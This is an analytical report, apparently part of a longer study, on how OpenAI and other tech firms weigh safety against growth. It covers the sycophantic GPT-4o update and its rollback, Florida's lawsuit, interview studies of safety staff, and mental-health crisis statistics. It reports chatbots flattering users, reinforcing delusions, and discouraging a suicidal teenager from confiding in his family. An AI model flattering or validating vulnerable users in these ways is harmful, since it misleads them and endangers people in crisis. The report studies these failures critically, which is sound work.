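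Even if the employees' account is right, this is weaker evidence of choosing growth over safety than the alleged decision on Instagram's private accounts. In the Instagram case, staff had estimated how many unwanted interactions the change would prevent, and a document gave growth as the reason for dropping it. At OpenAI, nobody seems to have estimated the harm that HH might do. The company chose a measured result over an impression, roughly as the economic theory of unmeasured work predicts.

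### Going back to the March version

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Vocal users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. When one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

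People liked HH in the test and hated it a few days later. Those who complained in public may have been a small minority. People may also enjoy a compliment until they are embarrassed to see the chatbot give everyone the same one. This is much easier to notice once millions of people are posting its replies, so a small A/B test can't measure that embarrassment.

OpenAI deserves credit for withdrawing HH within days, even though by its own measures it was the version people were most likely to come back to. The company probably acted partly out of fear of further ridicule, since a reputation for empty flattery could also drive customers away.

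But the version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, was also somewhat sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said after the complaints about HH that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to restore an earlier version because GG was better at maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

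In one respect this decision is more revealing than the launch of HH, because by then OpenAI knew about the problem. It accepted some sycophancy in return for a more capable model. That may have been right for most users, who benefited from better answers, but it carried a risk for those prone to delusions. OpenAI could have reduced this conflict by giving the older version to people whose conversations showed signs of distress, but it wasn't yet searching conversations for such signs.

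Some employees had worried about vulnerable users years before the update. In 2020, when the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders. She found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told the New York Times that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

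### Two Code Oranges

OpenAI uses colour codes to tell staff how urgent a problem is. It declared a "code orange" in spring 2025 over sycophancy and another in October over growth, according to Schechner and colleagues. Between the two, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered people less and challenged delusional thinking.

Some users found GPT-5 cold. In the October message, Turley told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who had access to it. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

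The target gave the company a reason to make ChatGPT warmer again, but it didn't require flattery. Staff could also try to meet it by making ChatGPT faster and more reliable, as Fidji Simo, the head of products, wanted. The deadline was a greater problem than the target number because, with less than three months to go, staff would have had reason to prefer changes that raised daily use quickly, even if a more honest chatbot would have kept more users over several years.

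In mid-October, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT act more like a friend for those who wanted it. Customers could choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid", and OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, reversing a policy from 2021. OpenAI also said that month that changes to GPT-5 had reduced answers that fell short of its mental health guidelines by 65 per cent.

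In early December, Altman declared a "code red" because Google was catching up. In his memo, he made improving the model through "better use of user signals" the top priority and said that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. User signals were the kind of training data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI says it now limits how much user feedback can influence training and balances it with expert review. If those limits work, the feedback could improve the model without making it sycophantic again. But the company was again aiming for a public ranking based on what people prefer in a brief comparison.

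### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block a launch based on testers' impressions even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, consider an early trial with volunteers, and explain the known limitations of each update.

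OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicised any case in which testers' unease stopped a launch. This is weak evidence that it broke the promise, because companies rarely announce products they decide not to release. In December 2025, executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve the model, but Schechner and colleagues don't report that those employees had safety concerns.

There is better evidence that the models improved. In October 2025, the advocacy group Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found a large improvement in simulated crises. One remaining weakness was GPT-5's response to people who felt addicted to chatbots. A good response might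 be to suggest using ChatGPT less, which would lower its return rate. There is no evidence, though, that this is why the model did badly.

A better model doesn't prove that OpenAI follows a better procedure. According to Georgetown Law, as of July 2025 the company had published only general descriptions of its fixes and hadn't arranged an independent check of them. OpenAI could show that it had kept its promise without revealing trade secrets, for example by letting an auditor compare testers' comments on recent models with the launch decisions.

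OpenAI may also have had tools that it didn't use. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, examined the chat logs of a man whom ChatGPT had drawn into a delusion about mathematics. According to Fortune (2025), Adler said that OpenAI had classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that could detect some of the chatbot's behaviour in that case. OpenAI could have run them on a sample of HH's answers before the launch and compared the results with those for earlier versions, even if the classifiers might have raised too many false alarms across hundreds of millions of users.

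### What became of GPT-4o

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that Altman brought the old model back for paying subscribers. Companies sometimes charge extra for a safety feature, but here OpenAI charged for access to the more sycophantic model.

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure understates how many people would have liked to use it, since the company had restored it only for subscribers. Even 0.1 per cent of 800 million users is 800,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some of them protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

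OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite that anger, which suggests it doesn't always give in to users who want a more agreeable chatbot. But by then it had built much of what they liked into newer models. It said their feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and that users could now adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Businesses could still build products on GPT-4o after its removal, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

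### Advertising and teenagers

The code red also delayed OpenAI's advertising plans because Altman wanted staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. The company postponed revenue to keep its users rather than to protect them. After a short delay, OpenAI introduced ads on its Free and Go plans in February 2026, days before it removed GPT-4o, according to AI News Hub's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026).

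Advertising can give OpenAI a financial reason to keep people talking, as it does for social media companies. Suppose each extra answer costs OpenAI a tenth of a cent in computing. If the user pays a flat monthly fee, the answer loses money unless it makes the user more likely to renew. If the user sees ads, it makes a profit once the ads shown with it earn more than that. There is no public evidence that ads have affected how OpenAI trains its models, but this incentive makes independent tests for sycophancy more important.

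In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections, features meant to encourage healthy use, and more parental controls. By default, it applies to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 and anyone the system estimates to be under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* that this version avoids both subjects.

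Instagram's Take a Break reached very few teenagers because they had to turn it on, a mistake OpenAI has avoided. How many teenagers OpenAI protects now depends on how often the system misclassifies them as adults. Refusing to discuss suicide also has a drawback, because some teenagers may ask a chatbot for help before they are ready to tell anyone they know.

### Florida's complaint

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. Part of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, almost a year before HH. The state alleges that OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat a Google release by a day and spent one week on a safety evaluation that needed months. It also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time.

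Much of this resembles a July 2024 Washington Post report, which the Sun Journal republished. Three people told the Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the launch date. One complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The Post wrote that testers squeezed the evaluations into a week despite employees' complaints, but it didn't report that Altman had overruled anyone.

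OpenAI told the Post that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, said a week had been enough time to complete the tests but was "not the best way to do it". He also said executives had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. If so, the tests could still have changed what OpenAI released, even though the launch party was already planned.

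The single week also covered only the preparedness tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers worked on the model from early March to late June 2024. They began about two months before the launch, though some of their work came too late to influence it.

More time would probably not have prevented the failure of April 2025. None of the tests measured sycophancy, so another month of them would most likely have produced the same good results. A rushed launch mainly raises concern about dangers the company already tests for.

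Florida goes further and alleges that OpenAI designed sycophancy to prolong conversations and sell more expensive subscriptions. The known facts support a weaker claim. OpenAI rewarded flattery by training on users' approval and choosing the version that brought them back most often, but no public document shows that anyone asked for flattery. The complaint also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer, we can't tell how much of that was sycophancy.

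OpenAI promised its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, 20 per cent of its computing power. Florida also alleges, citing a New Yorker article from April 2026, that the team got 1 to 2 per cent, mostly on the oldest computers with the worst chips. If this is accurate, it is a clear case of a company announcing a safety programme and then withholding most of the computing power it had promised. Internal records of how OpenAI allocated its computers could confirm or refute the allegation fairly easily.

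OpenAI responded to the suit by saying that it works continuously to strengthen its safeguards and that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT for legitimate purposes every day, according to a report carried by WZID. By January 2026 it had rolled out age prediction in most markets. This seems to conflict with Florida's claim that the free version had no gatekeeping or age verification at all, because estimating someone's age is a form of gatekeeping, though less reliable than verifying it.

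In September 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Florida's state courts (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling didn't decide whether the allegations are true. Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The request came about six weeks after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens.

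## Interviews and surveys: what safety staff and product managers report

The OpenAI testers who felt uneasy about HH had no numbers to counter its good A/B test results, and the company launched the model anyway. Safety staff elsewhere describe similar experiences. Researchers have interviewed well over two thousand people about this kind of work. These accounts are good evidence of how safety proposals fail inside a company, but much weaker evidence of how often they fail.

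### A review of 161 studies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar aims, so the review covers much more than safety features. Most of the studies (106) used interviews, with 27 people on average. Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research, part of a company that sells AI products.

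More than 120 of the studies report that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. The reviewers attribute the resulting shortages of staff, time and money to the pursuit of profit and the industry's fast pace. They counted studies that mention the problem, so the figure doesn't show what share of companies have it.

The reviewers cite six studies for a narrower finding, that leaders often openly push back when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch. Often the work is sidelined without open conflict, because managers assign engineers to the main product or the safety evaluation has to fit into whatever time the product team has left. Start-ups have even less capacity for this work, since many are struggling to survive.

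Staff reported four ways of winning support: making the work easier, appealing to long-term profit and reputation, pointing to customer demand, and citing current or expected laws. In two of the studies, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers asked for it. Customer demand should help most where the customer is a business that can refuse to buy, which has more leverage than teenagers on a free app.

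Several studies warn that companies persuaded by the profit argument may adopt safety tools mainly for publicity, or only when the tools suit the business. A team that wins approval for a filter by promising higher retention also gives its managers a reason to drop it if retention doesn't rise.

### Harms that are hard to count

For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held six online workshops with 33 people who worked on or studied content moderation (deciding what a platform allows and enforcing those decisions). Eighteen had worked in the technology industry, and the others included academics, non-profit staff and volunteer moderators. The workshops took place in June and July 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter and cut nearly a third of its trust and safety team.

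Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, said that at Facebook "anything introduced to reduce harm also reduces engagement". This is not always true, since Facebook's own quality filters increased activity in the long run. But someone who saw only short tests could easily believe it, and a team that believes it may never propose features that reduce harm.

Participants also struggled to show that their work had done any good. Joseph Seering, a researcher at Stanford, pointed out that it is easier to report how many posts a company has taken down than how many problems it has prevented. Suppose users write 1,000 abusive posts a day and moderators remove 80 per cent of them. A new prompt that asks people to reconsider before posting cuts abusive posts to 600 a day. Removals fall from 800 to 480, and the abusive posts that stay up fall from 200 to 120. Users are better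 off, but a team that judges itself by removals appears 40 per cent less productive.

A data scientist at Google who had previously worked at Facebook described a related bias toward inaction. When moderators wrongly remove a post, people complain at once. The harm from inaction appears later and is harder to measure, so "we tend to do nothing because it's easier to justify". This bias could arise even at a company that didn't care about engagement.

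Sometimes a safety feature loses for reasons unrelated to metrics. Del Harvey, who used to run trust and safety at Twitter, recalled that friends of Dick Costolo, then the chief executive, had told him users didn't need the Block button because they could mute people instead. Harvey thought removing it was a terrible idea. Twitter went ahead, and the change lasted about six hours. Costolo had trusted his friends more than his specialists, and changing the company's metrics would not have solved that problem.

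Most industry participants wanted companies to invest more in safety. But Matthew Katsaros, a former researcher at Facebook and Twitter, noted that Facebook had already spent billions and hired tens of thousands of people, and he didn't know whether the problem had got any better. His doubt is useful to weigh against the others' complaints, since people in any department tend to think it needs a bigger budget.

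### Promotion for shipping

Disabato also said that Facebook's performance reviews rewarded new features over the slow work of improving moderation. Béjar later testified that Meta's reviews rewarded usage. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) heard a similar complaint from product managers, who set a product team's priorities and schedule. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, they interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product jobs, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada, about the responsible use of generative AI.

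One interviewee, referred to as Jae, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Jae complained partly about safety reviewers who stop a launch without telling the team how to fix the problem. A product manager in that position loses a chance of promotion and learns nothing useful for the next attempt. A reviewer who offers a workable alternative should meet less resistance, even if the company keeps the same promotion rules.

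In the survey, 37 per cent of respondents named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly. More named a lack of resources (46 per cent) or uncertainty about what "responsibility" means (77 per cent). The last figure needs some caution because 27 per cent ticked "none", so at least 4 per cent must have ticked both unless the published figures contain an error.

The survey is also weaker evidence about technology companies than its subject suggests, because only about a fifth of respondents worked in information technology, while 16 per cent worked in manufacturing and 12 per cent in retail. About half were product managers, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. Many respondents may have used a chatbot at work without deciding whether to launch an AI product.

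The researchers also asked which precautions people took and whether their employer offered clear incentives for responsible use.

| Precaution | Share who took it | Significant link with clear incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting private data | 46.9% | No |
| Training in responsible AI | 42.6% | Yes |
| Asking about a model's data or limitations | 38.3% | Yes |
| Documentation and other transparency measures | 30.7% | No |
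| Methods for explaining a model's output | 30.4% | Yes |
| Tests for bias | 30.0% | Yes |
| Audits of AI tools | 25.4% | Yes |
| Adversarial testing (trying to make the system misbehave) | 14.2% | Yes |

Smith and colleagues conclude that individuals can take precautions that require little effort on their own, but need the organisation's support for more demanding ones. The two-task model predicts something similar, because a precaution that takes little time competes less with the work that earns a promotion. But the evidence for a sharp divide is weak. Asking about a model's limitations takes little effort, yet it was linked to incentives, and the two precautions that were not significantly linked to incentives still had a positive association with them.

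Stated principles, formal policies and support from leaders were linked to all eight precautions. The paper says some practices were up to fourteen times more likely under these conditions, but this figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood. It is the odds ratio of 14.44 between having a policy on generative AI and doing adversarial testing. If 3 per cent of people without a policy did such testing, that ratio would imply about 31 per cent of people with one did, or ten times the share. The difference is much smaller for common precautions. Stated principles had an odds ratio of 1.83 for protecting private data, so if 40 per cent of people without such principles took this precaution, about 55 per cent of people with them would.

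These links don't prove that a policy changes what people do. A company may have both policies and audits because its leaders care about safety or its customers demand them. Respondents also described both their employer and their own behaviour, so those who think well of their workplace may have answered both sets of questions favourably.

In earlier research, engineers and ethics specialists saw product managers as the people who decided whether to act on a concern. The product managers in this study mostly saw themselves as following standards set by their superiors. Some assumed that another team had already checked the product. If everyone thinks someone else is responsible, a known problem can reach users even though no one decided to accept it.

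### Influence without authority

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed account of what it takes to get a concern acted on in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former staff on responsible AI projects at technology companies. The interviews predate much of the boom in generative AI, but the problems the interviewees describe don't depend on a particular kind of model.

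Product teams were usually friendly to ethics staff, but difficulties arose when helping them would take time. An interviewee called Kate said a typical response was "I'm happy to help you." Another, Sam, said that teams agreed with her suggestions and then told her they had to get to launch. Ethics staff could not order changes and often had no budget for them, so they sometimes had to persuade the product team to pay for replacing a faulty dataset or running a fairness test.

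They therefore relied on personal influence. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, tried to find out which member of a team the others listened to, and made sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, had to keep asking engineers for help, but not so often that she annoyed them. How well a company protected its users could then depend on whether two employees got along.

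Reorganisations could quickly undo this work. James, another doctoral student, had three bosses during a three-month internship and no easy way to learn which projects the company had already tried. A change of manager also hurts a sales team, but the team usually keeps its targets, whereas an ethics specialist who depends on a few friendly colleagues for influence may have to start again.

James's job was to find evidence that adding friction (small obstacles that slow people or posts down) would save the company money. To convince managers, he had to show that the company would lose more without friction than with it, and he never saw evidence that strong while he worked there.

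A hypothetical case shows why this standard is so hard to meet. Suppose the friction costs $1 million in lost engagement, and without it there is a 10 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost $20 million. The expected loss from doing nothing is $2 million, so the friction is worth having even for a company that cares only about money. But nobody can prove that a scandal with a 10 per cent chance will happen, so managers who insist on proof will reject the friction every time. The calculation also leaves out harm to users that never becomes a scandal.

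Expressing fairness in numbers caused a different problem. When staff gave engineers tools to compare a model's accuracy for different groups of people, the engineers asked whether they had to reach 80 per cent or 85. They needed to know when they had finished, but often neither the law nor research supplied an answer. A team that can't say how much safety is enough will find it hard to compete with a growth team that has a quarterly target.

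Some product managers may not have known that their company had ethics specialists they could consult, and specialists whom nobody consults have no chance to object to a launch. The researchers used personal contacts to approach ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of an ethics team at their company. Six people are far too few to estimate how common this is.

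### The cost of speaking up

Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected that if a problem appeared close to a launch, he would be the one to find it and have to tell a team to stop, with no protection if people reacted badly. Sam called it risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on". Staff from minority backgrounds often felt the most pressure, because they cared about the harms and because colleagues took their criticism less well.

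When an employee delays a launch over a safety concern, the losses are visible and colleagues know whom to blame. If the launch goes ahead and nothing bad happens, the employee who objected looks wrong, even if the risk was real. Someone who expects to work with the same product team for years may therefore object only in the worst cases and not mention smaller problems that harm many people.

Some recent evidence suggests that this fear is not confined to ethics specialists. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported on a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns because they feared for their reputations. Taking a complaint outside the company can have worse consequences. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that whistleblowing had harmed people's careers in 43 to 57 per cent of its cases. However,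 these cases came from a range of industries and involved reports of wrongdoing, which are much more serious than asking for another week of tests.

Few AI companies make strong written promises to protect staff who speak up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety frameworks of 12 companies, and eight scored 10 per cent or less for such promises. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 arguably had the strongest commitments, and xAI scored 75 per cent. The grades cover only written commitments, and managers may treat critics better or worse in practice than those commitments suggest.

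### What worked

Kate had some success by avoiding the words "ethics" and "fairness". She told teams that she was there to help them make a better product, which everyone could support. This approach works well when users notice the problem, as they would with a voice assistant that doesn't understand their accent. It works less well for a flattering chatbot, because many users think flattery makes the product better.

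Interviewees in the study by Ali and colleagues also had better experiences when teams consulted them at the design stage, before anyone had trained a model or committed to a deadline. Changes take less work at that stage, so specialists need less influence to get them made. Dave found that the changes he suggested didn't make models less accurate, although teams often feared they would. Where that is true, running a quick test together may persuade a team more easily than arguing about values.

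A few interviewees worked at companies that required an early impact assessment. If the assessment classed a product as sensitive, a committee had to approve it. These interviewees generally liked the system because it brought in expert reviewers without anyone having to persuade the product manager first. It is close to the compulsory review that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory recommends for work that is hard to measure.

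Such procedures seem to have become more common. Deng and colleagues found that before 2023, tests for unfair treatment of different groups usually depended on a motivated individual or followed a public embarrassment. In later studies, many staff described established procedures and specialist jobs. Some companies had even made documenting AI systems one of the targets they judged staff by. Dave was once advised that getting the chief executive to adopt an ethics metric would change everything, and these targets are a modest version of that idea.

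Staff in several studies worried that documentation had become a box-ticking exercise. If a company sets a target for completed forms, employees have a reason to fill them in even when nobody changes the product after reading them.

The evidence of progress is weaker than the evidence of obstacles, because most early and late studies covered different people at different companies. In one exception, researchers interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and the interviewees thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. They were describing a change in attitudes, though, and many of the most recent studies still report too little time and too few staff.

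### Who took part and what they discussed

The studies may exaggerate conflict, partly because their questions focused on problems. Ali and colleagues told participants they were interested in barriers and challenges, and Blackwell began each workshop by asking people to list obstacles. Someone who had spent a year getting sensible changes approved would still have described the one that wasn't approved.

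Participants also gave their own explanations for why their proposals were rejected. A specialist may blame the company's priorities when the proposal actually failed because it wouldn't have worked, or would have annoyed millions of people for little benefit. The product manager who turned it down might give a different reason, but researchers rarely interviewed both sides of the same decision, and they usually didn't watch it being made. Only three of the 161 studies in the review reported using contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work.

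Relying on volunteers is another source of bias, and its direction is hard to guess. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, but those with the most damaging stories may have been less willing because they had more to lose. Blackwell, who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, recruited industry participants largely from people she already knew. This made it easier for them to speak freely but probably brought in people who shared her views.

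Of the 18 workshop participants with industry experience, 12 were working full-time for major technology companies, and 11 of those 12 stayed anonymous. These current employees' complaints resembled those of people who had left, which is relevant when weighing the testimony of former Meta staff.

Funding and recruitment could have biased the product manager study in favour of technology companies. Google paid for it, and a large Californian technology company sent the interview invitation to its staff and partners, with a promise that the company would not see the data. Interviewees still criticised their companies' incentives freely, and some described a gap between published principles and daily practice.

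Studies with very different participants and sponsors all report that launches and growth targets crowd out safety work. Their agreement makes this explanation believable, especially since Meta's internal documents show it happening in particular cases. But the studies don't establish how often these pressures decide the outcome of a safety proposal.

### Staff at the leading AI laboratories

This research offers the least evidence about the companies that build the most advanced models. Deng and colleagues note that most of their studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and they call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Outsiders learn about staff opinion there mainly from open letters, resignations and anonymous interviews.

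In 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the letter in a discussion of whistleblower protection, which it notes is generally weaker for private-sector employees than for public-sector ones.

In July 2026, employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Fortune reported in September that more than 1,300 of them had signed, far more people than any of the interview studies reached. But the signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's chief scientist, so the statement is poor evidence of a dispute between staff and management. It better fits the economists'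 picture of a race, in which even the people in charge would like to be able to slow down if their rivals did too.

Amodei had already admitted in February that Anthropic struggled to balance safety with commercial demands, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Chief executives seldom volunteer this, although it also suits a company that wants customers to see it as conscientious. In that admission, Amodei didn't identify any safety measure that Anthropic gave up.

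Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies who had quit in protest or gone public with their fears. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI, said that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety, according to Fortune (2026). Few people can compare the two from the inside, but this is a judgement about overall priorities by someone who disagreed with them strongly enough to leave.

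A November 2026 Axios investigation reached people who had stayed at OpenAI and Anthropic. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates and found that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable models, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. Staff also accused managers of putting the race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. These sources are closer to current decisions than any participant in the academic studies. But "many" could mean 5 per cent of staff or 50, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter.

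Companies have been surveyed more systematically than their employees have. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes a company survey with 16 questions on whistleblowing policies and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. A company can truthfully report that it has a channel for raising concerns without knowing how many employees are afraid to use it. An anonymous survey could ask all technical staff at one laboratory about the last time they wanted to delay or change a release, whether they said so, and what happened next.

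## Who bears the costs: users, schools, clinicians and regulators

Staff who lose an argument over a safety feature may also miss a promotion, but dropping the feature mostly harms people outside the company. Some lose money to scam ads. Others lose sleep or teaching time, and in the worst cases parents lose a child. The evidence on users, schools, clinicians and regulators describes the harm better than it shows how much of it a different design would have prevented.

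### Crises during conversations with ChatGPT

Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The reporters describe ChatGPT telling an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Adam Raine, a California teenager who had signed up for help with schoolwork, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025. It periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. He took his own life in April, and his parents sued OpenAI in August.

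These cases can't show how common such crises are, because the reporters were looking for them and a family that finds a disturbing chat log is more likely to come forward than one that never looks. The cases also don't prove that ChatGPT caused the crises. Some of these people might have become ill anyway, and someone who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot for hours because of the illness.

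The evidence is firmer on whether individual replies were bad. Discouraging a suicidal teenager from confiding in his family is dangerous, whether or not it changed what he did. After the Raine family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which the most troubled users are likely to have.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

Much larger numbers come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated what share of users showed possible signs of trouble in a given week, and tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind. The table converts the shares into people, using the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT had at the time.

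| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Number of users | Acceptable answers, earlier GPT-5 | Acceptable answers, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. The estimates are also sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI acknowledges. Its detection system has to accept some false alarms to catch more real cases. Suppose 0.02 per cent of users really show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and the system catches all of them but wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 other users. It would then flag 0.07 per cent of users, which is OpenAI's figure, but about seven in ten of them would be flagged wrongly.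 If the system instead raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases, the same figure would mean a true share of 0.14 per cent. OpenAI's post gives neither error rate, so the real number could be well above or below 560,000.

A weekly count also does not show how many people are affected over a year. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million. If half were new each week, it would be about 32 million.

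Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of people are prone to delusional thinking. Even 5 per cent of ChatGPT's users would be 40 million people. Most of them will never have a delusion about a chatbot, so the estimate doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure, but it means flattery could affect many people who are not yet in crisis.

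The most serious limitation is that the estimates count people in trouble, including those ChatGPT helped. Nobody has measured how many of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week are harmed or helped by their conversations. If 1% were harmed and 2% were helped, that would be 12,000 people harmed and 24,000 helped each week.

### What a different design could prevent

OpenAI's test results suggest that much of the risk is avoidable. Between one version of GPT-5 and the next, the share of acceptable answers in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions rose from 27 to 92 per cent. The company wrote these tests and scored the answers automatically, so the improvement for real users may be smaller. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 answers for OpenAI found that the updated model gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable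 answers than the older GPT-4o.

Chatbot safety also varies between companies. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots by having a language model play users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and mania and try to draw out unsafe replies. Another model scored the 810 conversations from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful). Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.0 and GPT-5 averaged 3.0, while Grok 4 had the worst score. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

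The simulated user and the judge were both Claude models, which might have favoured Claude, so the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score worsened to 1.9 but was still the lowest. Twenty-seven clinicians also rated some of the replies, and they agreed with the automated judge slightly more than with one another. This supports using an automated judge, but it also shows how much experts differ about what counts as a harmful reply.

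Companion apps may carry more risk than general chatbots. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports on 960 simulated conversations in which the user was thinking about or planning suicide. Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, such as validating hopelessness, compared with 5.0 for four general chatbots. But Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, while the other three general chatbots averaged about 2.7, so being a companion app explains less of the difference than the two group averages suggest. The apps also run on different models, so the test can't separate the effect of a model from the effect of the product built around it, although a company is responsible for both.

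After the month-long study in which the heaviest users had the worst outcomes, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break. The researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI didn't act on the idea for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. ChatGPT now has such a reminder. Nobody has shown that OpenAI delayed the reminder to protect usage, or that it would have helped people who were already convinced that they lived in a simulation.

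OpenAI could get much closer to an answer from its ordinary A/B tests, because a clearly higher rate of crisis signs in one group is good evidence against the version that group received. By the earlier formula for rare harms, detecting a rise of a fifth in that rate, from 0.07 to 0.084 per cent, would take about 615,000 people in each group. Each group would be less than a thousandth of ChatGPT's weekly users. False alarms would make a real difference harder to see, but they would occur in both groups. If OpenAI still has the data from its test of HH, the flattering version from April 2025, it could check whether users who got HH showed more signs of crisis than the others.

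### What users get from chatbots

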